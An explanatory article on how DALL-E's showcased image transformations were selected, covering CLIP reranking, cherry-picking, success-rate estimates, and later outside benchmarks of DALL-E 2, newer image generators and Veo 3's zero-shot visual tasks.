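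DALL-E did much worse on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, than on everyday scenes. Its FID was nearly 40 points worse than the best earlier system's. Ramesh and colleagues suggested that a model without specific training is less likely to do well on such specialized images, and that further training on them might help. Lost detail may also have contributed, since bird species often differ in small markings.

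### Overlap with the training images

DALL-E's training data included some of the test photographs because MS-COCO's images came from YFCC100M, one of the collections OpenAI used. To find the duplicates, Ramesh and colleagues used a network trained for the purpose to match each test image with its nearest neighbor in the training data. They sorted the matches by closeness, inspected them, and set a threshold meant to miss as few duplicates as possible.

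OpenAI's researchers found that the training data contained about 21% of the MS-COCO validation images and 12% of the CUB images. Removing these images did not significantly change the scores, so familiarity with the exact photographs does not explain DALL-E's results. But the researchers searched only for copies of test images, not for pictures that show a subject twice, such as a photograph above a sketch, which would be the relevant overlap for the transformations.

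### What the scores imply for image transformation

When DALL-E illustrates a caption, it can draw any cat that fits the words, so the workers never had to judge whether it had preserved a particular cat from a picture. A model could win every MS-COCO comparison and still ignore a photograph in its prompt. The poor score on birds also doesn't imply that DALL-E would fail to turn a photographed bird upside down, since FID depends heavily on texture and a blurry reflection can still be correct.

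The Raven's puzzles are closer to the transformations, because DALL-E had to use the picture it was given. But in a Raven's puzzle it had to infer the rule from the picture, while in a transformation the caption states the rule and the model has to apply it to a photograph full of irregular detail. DALL-E could have been good at either task and bad at the other.

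## Whether the published examples were cherry-picked

Cherry-picking means showing the best of many attempts as if they were typical. OpenAI published DALL-E's better images, but explained how it had chosen most of them. Critics and readers objected to the choice of images, captions and tasks, and to the lack of outside access. OpenAI's explanation largely answers the objection about images, at least for the blog post, but does much less to answer the other three.

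### How OpenAI chose the images

DALL-E generated 512 images for each caption in the blog post's interactive grids. CLIP then scored each image against the caption, and the page displayed the 32 with the highest scores, a procedure called reranking. OpenAI said it did no "manual cherry-picking" except for the thumbnails and the standalone images outside the grids. It also warned that reranking can have a "dramatic impact on sample quality", so it did not present the grids as typical output.

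The newsletter Dynamically Typed welcomed the arrangement because a separate neural network did the picking that researchers usually do themselves. Researchers who follow a fixed rule cannot quietly drop an embarrassing picture from a grid, and readers know how many attempts lie behind each one. But keeping the top 6.25% of images is still selection, and an accurate automatic ranker makes a model look better than it is as much as a careful person would.

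The paper's assurances are narrower than the blog post's. Ramesh and colleagues also ranked 512 samples for the paper, and they state that they did not hand-pick the captions or images in the figure comparing DALL-E with earlier systems. They make no such statement beside the cat sketch or the other transformations. When the Austin ML Journal Club, a reading group, discussed the paper in December 2022, most members were somewhat disappointed by its validation and could not tell whether the authors had cherry-picked the images. The authors had answered that question for the comparison figure, but the group's doubt was reasonable for the transformations.

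The cat sketch also benefited from a reduced sampling temperature. *GLIDE* (2021), a later paper on another OpenAI image generator, gives an idea of how much this can help. It describes a test in which people compared that model's pictures with DALL-E's. Without reranking, GLIDE won on realism 91% of the time when DALL-E ran at its normal temperature of 1, and 84% of the time at 0.85. On matching the caption, GLIDE's win rate fell only from 83% to 80%. These results are for ordinary captions, and the temperature for the cat sketch may have been different.

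### Estimating the success rate from a grid

Let p be the success rate, the share of unselected samples that do the task correctly. A batch of 512 samples then contains 512p correct images on average, or about 5 if p is 1%. A perfect ranker, which scores every correct image above every incorrect one, would put all 5 in the grid. A ranker that picks at random would show 0.3 correct images on average, and about 72% of its grids would contain none.

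| Success rate | Correct images among 512 | Correct images in the grid, perfect ranker | Correct images in the grid, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 6.25% | 32 | about 30 | 2 |
| 25% | 128 | 32 | 8 |
| 50% | 256 | 32 | 16 |

(The figures are averages. At 6.25%, some batches contain fewer than 32 correct images, so even a perfect ranker sometimes falls slightly short of a full grid.)

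Readers of the blog post had the opposite problem, since they could see the grid but did not know p. Suppose a reader counts c correct images. At least c of the 512 samples were correct, so p is probably not much below c/512. An upper limit requires an assumption about the ranker. If CLIP did no worse than random choice, correct images were at least as common in the grid as in the whole batch, so p is probably not much above c/32. Leaving aside sampling error,

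c/512 ≤ p ≤ c/32

The upper limit is always 16 times the lower one. Eight correct images in the grid imply a success rate between 1.6% and 25%, and a grid of all correct images implies a rate between 6.25% and 100%. The upper limit holds only if CLIP selects images at least as well as random choice. If CLIP could do worse, all 480 images that the reader cannot see might be correct, and 8 correct images in the grid would be compatible with a success rate of 95%.

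A reader who knew how strongly CLIP's ranking favored correct images could better estimate DALL-E's success rate. If CLIP was L times as likely as random choice to put a correct image in the grid, the success rate p is about c/(32L), where c is the number of correct images among the 32 shown and L can be as high as 16. Sixteen correct images would mean a success rate of 50% if L is 1, 12.5% if L is 4, and 3.1% if L is 16. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of L for any of the transformations.

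Mistakes in a grid are informative too. A perfect ranker would include an incorrect image only if the batch contained fewer than 32 correct ones. The melted and many-spouted teapots therefore mean that either fewer than 6.25% of DALL-E's attempts at a broken teapot were correct, or CLIP ranked some bad teapots above good ones.

Single images need a different calculation. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

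pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1% and k is 512, pass@k is 99.4%. Someone looking for one good thumbnail would almost always find it, even though the model failed 99 times out of 100. Pass@k is a legitimate measure as long as readers know k, and a later evaluation of Google's video generator Veo 3 reports it for 10 attempts. It suits an illustrator who is happy to look through dozens of drafts for the best one, but a program that edits photographs without supervision needs a high p.

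### What selection could not add

One success shows that a model can do something, provided the model was unlikely to succeed by luck. Picking one image out of 512 adds at most 9 bits of information, since 2⁹ = 512. The lower part of the cat picture consisted of 544 tokens, which can carry up to 7,072 bits. No ranker could have found a drawing of a cat among 512 grids of random tokens, so DALL-E itself must have produced recognizable sketches, at least occasionally.

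Nine bits of selection can achieve much more when a task has only a few plausible outcomes. In DALL-E's picture of a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, the sweater could be on the hedgehog, on the dog, on both or on neither. A model that chose among these at random would get about a quarter of 512 images right, or 128, which is four times as many as the grid can hold. A good ranker could then fill the grid with correct images, so the grid would be poor evidence of variable binding, the ability to attach each property to the right object. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that DALL-E handled this caption inconsistently, sometimes putting sweaters on both animals or drawing a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

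Cherry-picking is a more serious objection to some of OpenAI's examples than to others. An upside-down copy of a particular photograph would be impressive even if it appeared once in 512 attempts. For captions that specify which of two objects has which color, readers need to know the success rate.

### How good a judge CLIP was

Reranking clearly improved DALL-E's scores on everyday captions. Ramesh and colleagues varied the number of samples from which CLIP chose and measured two automatic scores on MS-COCO: FID and the Inception Score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to classify. Both improved as the number rose to 32, with diminishing gains after that.

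The gains from ranking more images should flatten somewhat with any ranker. If CLIP's scores for a caption followed a bell curve, the best of 32 images would score about 2.1 standard deviations above the average and the best of 512 about 3.0, so the first 32 would provide most of the benefit.

If the model rarely succeeded at the transformations, the extra samples could still have determined whether there was a correct image to show. For a task with a 1% success rate, a batch of 32 has about a 28% chance of containing a correct image, compared with 99.4% for a batch of 512. Everyday captions are easy enough that most batches of 32 probably contain a decent picture.

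*GLIDE* also shows how reranking with CLIP affected human judgments of DALL-E's images. At DALL-E's normal temperature, reranking raised its share of wins against GLIDE from 17% to 29% on matching the caption, but only from 9% to 11% on realism. At the lower temperature, its share on realism fell slightly. Each figure rests on 1,000 comparisons, so changes of two or three points could be chance. CLIP seems to have been useful for finding images that fit the caption but not much use for finding realistic ones.

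High CLIP scores can also mislead. The GLIDE team compared two ways of steering their model while it generated an image, one that used CLIP and one that didn't. Steering with CLIP raised CLIP scores much more, but people preferred the other method's images for both realism and fit to the caption. The researchers suspected that steering with CLIP had exploited errors in CLIP's scoring. Reranking is less prone to this because it only chooses among images that DALL-E has already generated, but it still favors images whose CLIP scores are too high.

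The published grids contain some errors. *Tell Me a Picture*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, notes that some of DALL-E's pentagonal clocks had six or seven sides. CLIP is weak at counting, so it was a poor filter for such mistakes. For captions that depend on counting, the grid may be little better than a random sample, so its share of correct images may be close to DALL-E's true success rate.

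The same reasoning may apply to part of the cat task. CLIP could presumably tell whether a picture contained a sketch. To check for the "exact same cat", it would have had to compare the two halves of the picture, and neither the post nor the paper tests whether it could. If it could not compare them, the grids exaggerate how often DALL-E drew a sketch at all but more fairly show how often its sketches resembled the photograph.

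### The choice of captions

OpenAI disclosed how many images it generated for each caption, but not how many captions it tried. This matters because DALL-E was sensitive to wording. OpenAI reported that putting "professional high quality" before "illustration" or "emoji" sometimes improved the results, and that it had repeated or reworded the captions for several of the grids. In *The drawings of DALL-E*, on her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane wrote that DALL-E can also produce terrible drawings, and has no indication that a user wants good ones unless the caption asks for them.

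The formula for pass@k works for wordings as well. If one wording in ten gets a model to do a task, a team that tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. The resulting grid would honestly follow the rule of showing the top 32 of 512, and a user who typed the request in the most natural way would still probably be disappointed. (The numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones.)

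Google researchers later described this kind of selection openly. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), which introduced an image generator called Parti, calls it "growing the cherry tree". Someone tries a caption, looks at the results, changes the wording and tries again, so the caption has already been selected before anyone picks an image. The researchers say that their most impressive examples came from this process and do not typically represent what a user would get in a single attempt. They also defend the practice as a way of finding a model's breaking points. That defense is fair for exploration, because anyone would have to search for a wording that works to discover an ability that a model does not show by default. However, the results of that search are little evidence of how often ordinary requests succeed.

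The blog post's menus made it somewhat harder for OpenAI to show only captions that worked well. CNN Business' *A radish in a tutu walking a dog?* gives the example of changing "an armchair in the shape of an avocado" into "a clock in the form of a Rubik's cube". OpenAI wrote the templates and the lists of words, but readers could still see many combinations that nobody would have chosen to promote the model. In the BBC's *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu*, Mark Riedl points to some of these, failed attempts to combine a snail and a harmonica, though he adds that he is not sure how to combine them either.

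Riedl also suggested that the captions may have suited DALL-E because similar pictures already existed. His web searches for "burrito animals" and "cartoon daikon" turned up images like DALL-E's, which suggested that it had copied some of its work. Shane came to the opposite view after searching for "capybara in a wizard hat playing a grand piano" and finding nothing that DALL-E could have copied. Both may be right about their own examples. A model trained on many pictures of cartoon radishes may still have to produce one of a radish walking a dog without an example to copy.

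An experiment with Parti shows how much the choice of captions can affect the result. The researchers compared its images with those from a search engine that returned the best match from about 4 billion training images. On MS-COCO's everyday captions, people preferred Parti's image as the better match in 55.2% of cases, so the search engine did almost as well. On more difficult captions written by the researchers, people preferred Parti's image in 75.9% of cases. Odd captions are therefore a better test of whether a model can make something new. OpenAI had good reason to ask for avocado armchairs, even though the images were also good publicity.

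CNN Business came closest to an independent choice of captions when it sent OpenAI four of its own. The pandas eating cotton candy came out well, and the Empire State Building at sunset was roughly recognizable. The boats looked odd, and only one of the images had a clear "happy birthday" written on it. Many of the pictures of a flamingo playing tennis with a cat were strange. Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on DALL-E, told CNN that the model was successful at some things and "kind of brittle" at others. Four captions are too few to estimate a success rate, none of them involved transforming an existing image, and OpenAI still ran the model. But the mixed results suggest that the published grids were better than what an outsider would have got.

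### The choice of tasks

Selection also happens when researchers decide which abilities to write about. OpenAI found the image transformations by exploring a finished model, and it did not list the kinds of task it tried but left out. The eleven transformations it named might have been nearly everything the team attempted or the best of a hundred. DALL-E could sometimes do them in either case, but the first would suggest a broad ability to edit images, while the second would suggest a collection of lucky exceptions.

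OpenAI published some of DALL-E's failures. Its post reports that DALL-E confused colors more often as a scene gained objects, became less reliable as the text it had to write got longer, and sometimes drew a snail and a faucet separately when asked to merge them. The post also included the broken teapots and the nearly complete failure on the hardest Raven's puzzles. AI Weirdness credits the team with showing such examples. A company trying only to impress would have had little reason to include them, so they are some evidence against severe filtering of tasks. They don't rule it out, because OpenAI may have published only the failures it found interesting.

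Critics could cite OpenAI's own admissions, such as its report that DALL-E did worse with a green cube on a red cube on a blue cube than with a hedgehog made of lettuce. Felix Hill, a research scientist at DeepMind, discusses this result in *Why composition is DALL-E’s strength, not its weakness*. He accepts that DALL-E is less systematic than a young child, but argues that it was probably better at combining concepts than any earlier machine. His evidence is how well the successful pictures fit people's expectations, such as lettuce leaves placed where the hedgehog's spikes would be. Cherry-picking does not weaken this argument much, because Hill is describing what the best images contain, though it would weaken a claim that DALL-E usually combined concepts so well.

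The choice of tasks may have concealed harmful outputs that DALL-E could produce, and these omissions probably had nothing to do with making the model look capable. Shane noticed that the menus offered animals, food and household items. She suspected that DALL-E could also draw violent pictures and would show racial or gender bias if asked for a "doctor" or a "manager".

### The lack of outside access

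Outsiders could not run DALL-E, so they had to take the disclosed procedure on trust. Shane wrote that she would "dearly love to try some experiments". There is no evidence that OpenAI misreported its procedure, but even an accurate description would not have shown her how DALL-E would handle a caption missing from the menus.

Some critics had already struggled to get access to OpenAI's models. Gary Marcus writes in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked to test GPT-3 in 2020. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, promised to invite them and give them priority, saying that fair criticism helps progress. According to Marcus, the invitation never came, and Brockman did not reply when Marcus later asked publicly about DALL-E 2, DALL-E's 2022 successor.

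Marcus is a longstanding critic of OpenAI's approach, and his complaint concerns other models, but it points to a problem that no rule for selecting images can solve. A company that decides who may test a model can influence the published evidence without choosing any images, because people who expect a model to fail tend to try different captions from people who admire it. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021, about 18 months after announcing it. It never opened the original DALL-E this way, so outside researchers had to run their tests on copies and successors.

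## Outside tests of DALL-E's copies and successors

Outside researchers could not run the original DALL-E, so they tested open imitations of it and, from 2022, DALL-E 2, which OpenAI let people on a waiting list try. Most of these tests measured how well a picture matched its caption. They provide much more evidence about counting, spatial relations and variable binding than about transforming a photograph.

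### Counting and placing objects in open models

In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) tested minDALL-E and DALL-E Small, two open imitations that share DALL-E's general design of an autoencoder and a transformer. They also tested Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model, which instead starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears.

Each caption described a single object, one to four objects of the same kind, or two objects with one above, below, left or right of the other. The objects were of 15 kinds, such as dogs and airplanes. A separate network located the objects in each generated image, and a program compared them with the caption. To check this method, the researchers ran it on correct images from a 3D simulator.

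| Images | Right object | Right number | Right spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Small | 57.5% | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| minDALL-E | 89.9% | 47.5% | 50.7% |
| Stable Diffusion | 96.2% | 37.8% | 7.9% |
| Simulator (correct images) | 100.0% | 97.8% | 96.2% |

Stable Diffusion drew the most recognizable objects but might draw five dogs instead of three, or leave out one of the two objects in a caption about spatial relations.

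These scores are not zero-shot, because Cho and colleagues first trained each model further on images from the simulator. Even after this training, Stable Diffusion got only 7.9% right on spatial relations, although the 13,500 training scenes covered at most 900 combinations of two objects and a relation, an average of at least 15 scenes for each. Using half as many training images made little difference, so a shortage of examples probably wasn't the problem. MinDALL-E's 50.7% shows that such a model can learn spatial relations when trained on them, but not that it had already learned them from captioned web images.

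The gap between the two imitations shows that a copy's results may not hold for the original. Someone who tested only DALL-E Small might have concluded that DALL-E's design could hardly handle spatial relations.

Open models also made it possible to check Janelle Shane's suspicion about gender bias. Cho and colleagues generated pictures of people in 83 professions without specifying a gender. On a scale from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female), minDALL-E averaged −0.25 and Stable Diffusion −0.42.

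### One image in ten or all ten

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave DALL-E 2 14 captions designed to test weaknesses they suspected it had. They used the default settings and judged all ten images produced for each caption. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but no caption produced ten.

The authors do not list the five successes, but some are clear from their comments on individual images. One of ten images showed an elephant behind a tree with its trunk visible on one side and its back legs on the other. Six of ten clearly showed a couple in evening wear caught in heavy rain without umbrellas. When the authors asked for the couple as an oil painting, five images were right, but only two were right in another attempt with a nearly identical caption. Ten images are evidently too few to measure a success rate with any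 precision.

One moderately reliable model would produce both headline results, although they seem to conflict. The chance of at least one correct image in ten, or pass@10, reaches 50% when the success rate for a caption is only 6.7%. The chance of ten correct images is the success rate to the tenth power, which reaches 50% only at a rate of 93.3%. A model between those rates will usually pass the "one of ten" standard and fail the "all ten" standard. At a success rate of 60%, as in the first batch of rain pictures, it would almost certainly produce at least one correct image but would get all ten right only 0.6% of the time.

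Marcus and colleagues think it is fair to judge a tool for graphic artists by the best of ten images, or even a hundred, but they want a much higher standard for AI trusted with safety-critical work.

Even the "one of ten" standard is stricter than OpenAI's selection from batches of 512, since a model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time would fail that standard about 90% of the time.

### Eight kinds of grammar

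Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) later tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical phenomena: reflexive pronouns, passives, word order, coordination, comparatives, negation, ellipsis (leaving out words the listener can fill in) and structural ambiguity. They wrote five sets of prompts for each phenomenon and graded the four or eight images DALL-E 2 generated for each set.

The graders found at least one correct image in 23 of the 40 sets, but only one set was entirely correct. It showed a woman eating a red apple and a man eating a green one. Accuracy averaged about 30%, from 5% for passives to 50% for structural ambiguity, where the graders accepted either meaning of the sentence.

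Some of the successes may not have required grammar. DALL-E 2 scored 75% on a plate with "more peas than carrots", but a typical picture of peas and carrots probably has more peas anyway. When asked for more cucumbers than strawberries, it produced more strawberries in every image. The test did not include a plate with more carrots than peas, which would have shown whether the comparison in the prompt affected the images.

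Some of the failures are debatable too. For "The plate was broken by the woman", all four images scored zero because none showed a woman. A photograph of a broken plate is a reasonable but incomplete illustration of that sentence, and a casual user might be less strict about such omissions.

Leivada and colleagues point out that young children master these constructions, and conclude that the failures reflect a qualitative difference between human language processing and current AI. The comparison is uneven, since the studies they cite are about what children say and understand, whereas DALL-E 2 had to produce a correct picture. A test of one system also can't support such a broad conclusion, because DALL-E 2's unusual design may explain many of its errors.

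### Why DALL-E 2 mixed up descriptions

DALL-E 2 generates images with a diffusion model derived from GLIDE, not as a sequence of image tokens. CLIP condenses the caption into a fixed-length list of numbers, which guides the diffusion model.

Swimmer963 (2022), in the forum post *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, reported on probably dozens of hours of experiments. Given a list of eight objects for a room, DALL-E 2 consistently included at least seven. But when a caption described two characters, the model seemed to assign their traits mostly at random. It did better if the characters differed in exactly one respect, such as hair color. Swimmer963 noticed that this improvement could be an illusion, because if a caption asks for one person with red hair and one with blue, assigning the colors at random still produces a correct picture. A test of variable binding needs at least two traits per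 character, so that a swap is visible.

Commenting on the post, a user called gwern blamed CLIP. The mismatched images in its training batches rarely show the same objects in a different arrangement, so CLIP can usually match images to captions without distinguishing a red box on a blue box from a blue box on a red box. If the list of numbers doesn't record which box is on top, the image generator cannot recover it. A test that Marcus and colleagues cite gives this explanation some support. In it, CLIP and similar models did not do significantly better than chance at matching images to captions that used the same words in different orders.

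Counting was also less reliable on harder tasks. In *Human Evaluation of Text to Image Models* (2022), DALL-E 2 received 91.8% of the maximum score from human raters on easy counting tasks, but 51.4% on medium ones and 54.0% on hard ones.

Gwern expected a better text network and larger models to fix most of these problems, and soon pointed to Google's Imagen, which relied less on CLIP and was better at combining objects. Gwern was more optimistic than Leivada and colleagues. Their disagreement could be tested, and the blogger Scott Alexander made a public bet on a similar question.

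### Attempts to repeat the two-panel transformation

Nobody appears to have published a replication of OpenAI's two-panel transformations on either an open imitation of DALL-E or DALL-E 2. The imitations were suited to the task in principle, because they generate images as sequences of tokens, as DALL-E does, but Cho and colleagues gave them only captions.

DALL-E 2 had no such sequence to continue, but it had an editing tool that let a user mark a region of an image, describe the whole picture in words and have the system redraw that region. Someone could have placed a photograph in the upper half of a canvas and asked for a sketch of it in the lower half. In the comments on Swimmer963's post, gwern suggested a similar way to copy an artistic style but did not report trying it. *Playing with DALL·E 2* describes erasing a cat from a mirror and changing the prompt to be about a dog, and calls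 the result sensible. This tested whether the tool could fill a gap plausibly, which is easier than making a specified copy of the rest of the picture.

The closest attempt came from a forum user who remembered that the original DALL-E could draw almost the same image twice in one picture. The user asked for a photograph of a village in 1900 with "the same photo colorized on the bottom". Someone with access to DALL-E 2 ran the prompt and called the result fairly decent, though the system seemed more likely to put the colorized version on top.

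DALL-E 2 generated both villages, so it did not have to preserve a supplied photograph. It reversed their order through a binding error, attaching the color to the wrong panel. OpenAI's cat sketch could not have failed this way because the photograph already occupied the top of the picture.

The lack of a replication is only weak evidence that the ability was rare or fragile, because few people seem to have tried. Forum users preferred to ask for amusing pictures, such as penguins playing poker. Without a replication, OpenAI's own examples are the only direct evidence of the two-panel ability in models of that period. Later generators accept an image and an instruction together, and researchers have tested some of them on supplied images with tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation.

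### Current scores on binding, counting and relations

Image generators have improved greatly on simple versions of the captions that DALL-E 2 got wrong. *GenEval* (2023), now a common test, found that models at the time still struggled with spatial relations and with binding, which it tests by asking for two objects in different colors. The test uses 553 short prompts, with four images for each, according to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026).

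*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) gives these scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, and two much newer systems:

| Model | Counting | Position | Color binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44% | 7% | 17% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 | 85% | 75% | 61% |
| Alibaba's Qwen-Image (best setup reported) | 93% | 87% | 83% |

The newest models may be better than such scores suggest, because GenEval's automatic grader is now a source of error. In *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for improving generated images, GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 of the method's images that the grader had failed. It judged 190 of them correct.

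Scores are lower on harder captions. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators on thousands of captions built from templates and 250 written by people. GPT-Image-1 scored 0.59 for color binding on the template captions and 0.31 on the human-written ones, which included metaphors and crowded scenes. It scored 0.60 for counting on the template captions, but the scoring gives half credit for drawing an object in the wrong quantity. If no objects were missing, a score of 0.60 would mean that only one count in five was exactly right.

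These numbers are also uncertain. Pramanik and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ratings of 500 images and found a correlation of only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. For GenEval on the same images, the correlation was about zero. Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the large gains since 2022, but small differences between current models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

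*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) contains 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible. Its strict score counts an image as correct only if it meets every requirement. On quantity and precision, which includes drawing large numbers of objects and exact angles, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 17.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 13.2%. On spatial and 3D reasoning, Nano Banana Pro scored 11.2% and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 18.4%. The earlier GPT-Image-1 scored only 2.7% on the first category and 1.3% on the second, so models are improving here too. The benchmark has no separate category for binding.

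Results still depend on how the prompt is worded. When Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on quantity rose from 13.2% to 24.3%, but its score on spatial reasoning fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw each picture, had the best result on quantity, 40.8%. Code can produce exactly 35 objects by repeating an instruction 35 times, though the researchers found the pictures less attractive.

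## Zero-shot visual tasks in later video and image generators

Users can prompt Veo 3, the video generator Google DeepMind released in 2025, with an image and a written instruction, much as OpenAI prompted DALL-E in its two-panel demonstrations. The image becomes the first frame of an eight-second video, and Veo 3 generates the rest, whereas DALL-E generated a second panel below the photograph. A user who wants a sketch therefore asks for a video in which the photograph turns into one.

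Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, used this setup to look for tasks that Veo 3 could do without task-specific training. They generated 18,384 videos. They judged 744 of these by eye, 12 for each of 62 tasks. The other 17,640 cover seven tasks that they scored in more detail, and include videos from the earlier Veo 2 for comparison.

### Sixty-two tasks judged by eye

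The 62 tasks range from sharpening a blurred photograph to solving a small sudoku. For each task, the researchers counted how many of the 12 videos completed it. Several tasks resemble the transformations that OpenAI published for DALL-E.

| Task | Successful videos out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Removing noise from a photograph | 12 |
| Turning an animal into a sketch of it with its family | 12 |
| Reducing a photograph to its edges | 11 |
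| Replacing the background with white | 10 |
| Repainting a scene in the style of the artist Hundertwasser | 9 |
| Covering each object in a flat color (segmentation) | 4 |
| Leading a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Coloring a black-and-white picture | 1 |

The sketch task is the closest to OpenAI's cat example, but it tested whether Veo 3 would recognize a cat by its shape when the texture was misleading. Twelve successes therefore don't show that the sketches preserved a particular cat, which was the hard part of OpenAI's caption. Coloring is the reverse of OpenAI's grayscale conversion, and much harder. Noise removal hardly counts as an untrained task, since diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise.

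Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, and a rate near 1 as a sign that it is reliable. Readers of OpenAI's blog post could not make that distinction because they never saw the unselected samples. Twelve videos still give only a rough estimate, since a model with a true success rate of 20% has about a 7% chance of failing all 12.

The researchers also reported more than a dozen kinds of failure. Veo 3 could not make a proper depth map, which shows how far each part of a scene is from the camera. It did little more than separate the foreground from the background. It also failed to find all the differences between two pictures. In its video of a glass falling to the floor, the glass stayed whole and came to rest upright.

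### Best frames and ten attempts

Veo 3 tends to keep animating a scene after finishing the task, so a video may contain a good outline drawing halfway through and a spoiled one at the end. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore scored both the last frame, which can be chosen in advance, and the best frame, meaning the one closest to the correct answer.

An eight-second video at 24 frames per second has 192 frames, so ten videos have 1,920. This pool is larger than the 512 samples from which CLIP chose DALL-E's published images, although neighboring frames are nearly identical. Best-frame selection is also more accurate than CLIP's because it uses the correct answer. A high best-frame score means that Veo 3 produced a good result at some point, but a user without the answer would not know which frame to keep.

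Most of the scored tasks also allowed ten attempts per input:

| Task | Veo 3, ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection, 50 photographs | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist model |
| Segmentation, 50 easy photographs | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Lining up the animals in a picture, 54 pictures | up to 93% | 69% for random guessing |
| 5×5 mazes, 50 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

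The first two rows give the best score among ten attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two are pass@10 rates.

The edge detection score may understate what Veo 3 can do, because the model lost points for tracing foliage and tire profiles that the people who prepared the test had left out. The segmentation score may overstate its ability, since each photograph contained only one to three large objects. Changing the requested background from white to green raised the segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.74. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the widespread use of green screens in video may explain this.

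The 93% for animals looks less impressive when compared with guessing. The program checked only whether the final frame contained the right number of animals, from one to nine. A random guess would be right one time in nine, and at least one of ten guesses would be right 69% of the time.

In the maze test, a red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall. A program followed the circle through the video and rejected any illegal move. Suppose that all the mazes were equally hard and that each attempt succeeded with probability p. Then

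1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78, which gives p ≈ 0.14

If some mazes were easier than others, the average success rate for a single attempt must have been higher than 14%. It could have been as high as 78% if Veo 3 solved some mazes every time and the others never. The same calculation gives Veo 2 a rate of at least 1.5%. Veo 3 clearly improved on Veo 2, but it could have solved 78% of the mazes within ten attempts and still failed on most individual attempts.

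Repeated attempts are more useful for tasks whose results are easy to check. A simple program can check whether a path through a maze is valid, so a user could generate ten videos and keep one that works. To check a segmentation this way, the user would already need a correct one to compare it with.

### The prompt rewriter and the wording of prompts

Veo 3's public interface includes a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it, so some solutions may come from the language model. Wiedemer and colleagues think this is likely for the sudoku, where the rewriter could have worked out the missing numbers and put them in the prompt. They treated the rewriter and the video model as one system, but also tested whether the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve several key tasks from the image alone. It could not reliably do the maze, symmetry or robot-steering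 tasks. The rewriter is therefore an unlikely source of Veo 3's successes on those tasks, but it could still explain successes on others.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected Veo 3's success rate. In one test, Veo 3 had to mirror a colored pattern from the left half of a grid onto the right half, with every cell correct. Across ten prompts, its single-attempt success rate ranged from 8% to 48% on 25 familiar shapes and from 4% to 68% on 25 random patterns. With the plain instruction "Reflect this pattern along the central, vertical axis", it succeeded on 28% of the shapes and 40% of the random patterns. Asking it to do this instantly and leave the existing pattern unchanged raised those rates to 48% and 68%.

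Wiedemer and colleagues say that they chose their prompts carefully and describe their results as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. This is reasonable as a claim about ability, because a better prompt might always exist. As with OpenAI's captions for DALL-E, the results probably overstate how well the model handles ordinary requests, but the Veo 3 study does show how much wording mattered on at least one task.

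### Visual analogies

Veo 3 also completed visual analogies. Each grid showed one object before and after a change, along with a second, unchanged object, and the model had to draw the second object with the same change applied. Because the grid contains a worked example, the task is closer to one-shot than zero-shot. It resembles the Raven's matrices that OpenAI gave to DALL-E. A language model compared each drawing with three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%.

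Veo 3 usually succeeded when the change was in color or size, but it scored below 33% when the object had been reflected or rotated. In those cases it tended to reflect or rotate the second object, but along the wrong axis. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts lowered the score because the model kept making the same mistake.

Veo 3 could often reflect a pattern when the prompt told it to, but it performed worse than chance when it had to infer the reflection from an example. The two tests used different kinds of pictures, which makes the results harder to compare. Still, they suggest that a model's ability to follow an instruction to transform an image, as DALL-E did with upside-down cats, is weak evidence that it can work out a transformation for itself.

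### A more critical test of video models

In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion about Veo 3. They had experts turn questions from existing tests of visual reasoning into instructions for a video, such as drawing a line in a geometry problem or moving an object along a path. The resulting benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 items in 12 categories. Each model generated six videos per item, and the researchers counted all six instead of only the best.

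Veo 3 did well on short, simple tasks but failed on longer ones. In a geometry problem described in the supplement to *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, it joined two labeled points correctly in five of six videos. In mazes with many branches, it took wrong turns and jumped between positions. In connect-the-dots drawings, it often joined the dots in the wrong order and sometimes kept drawing after the picture was complete. It also distorted the organs when zooming in on a medical scan.

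The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade videos from six models on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and Veo 3 scored 1.45. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as zero-shot reasoners on their own.

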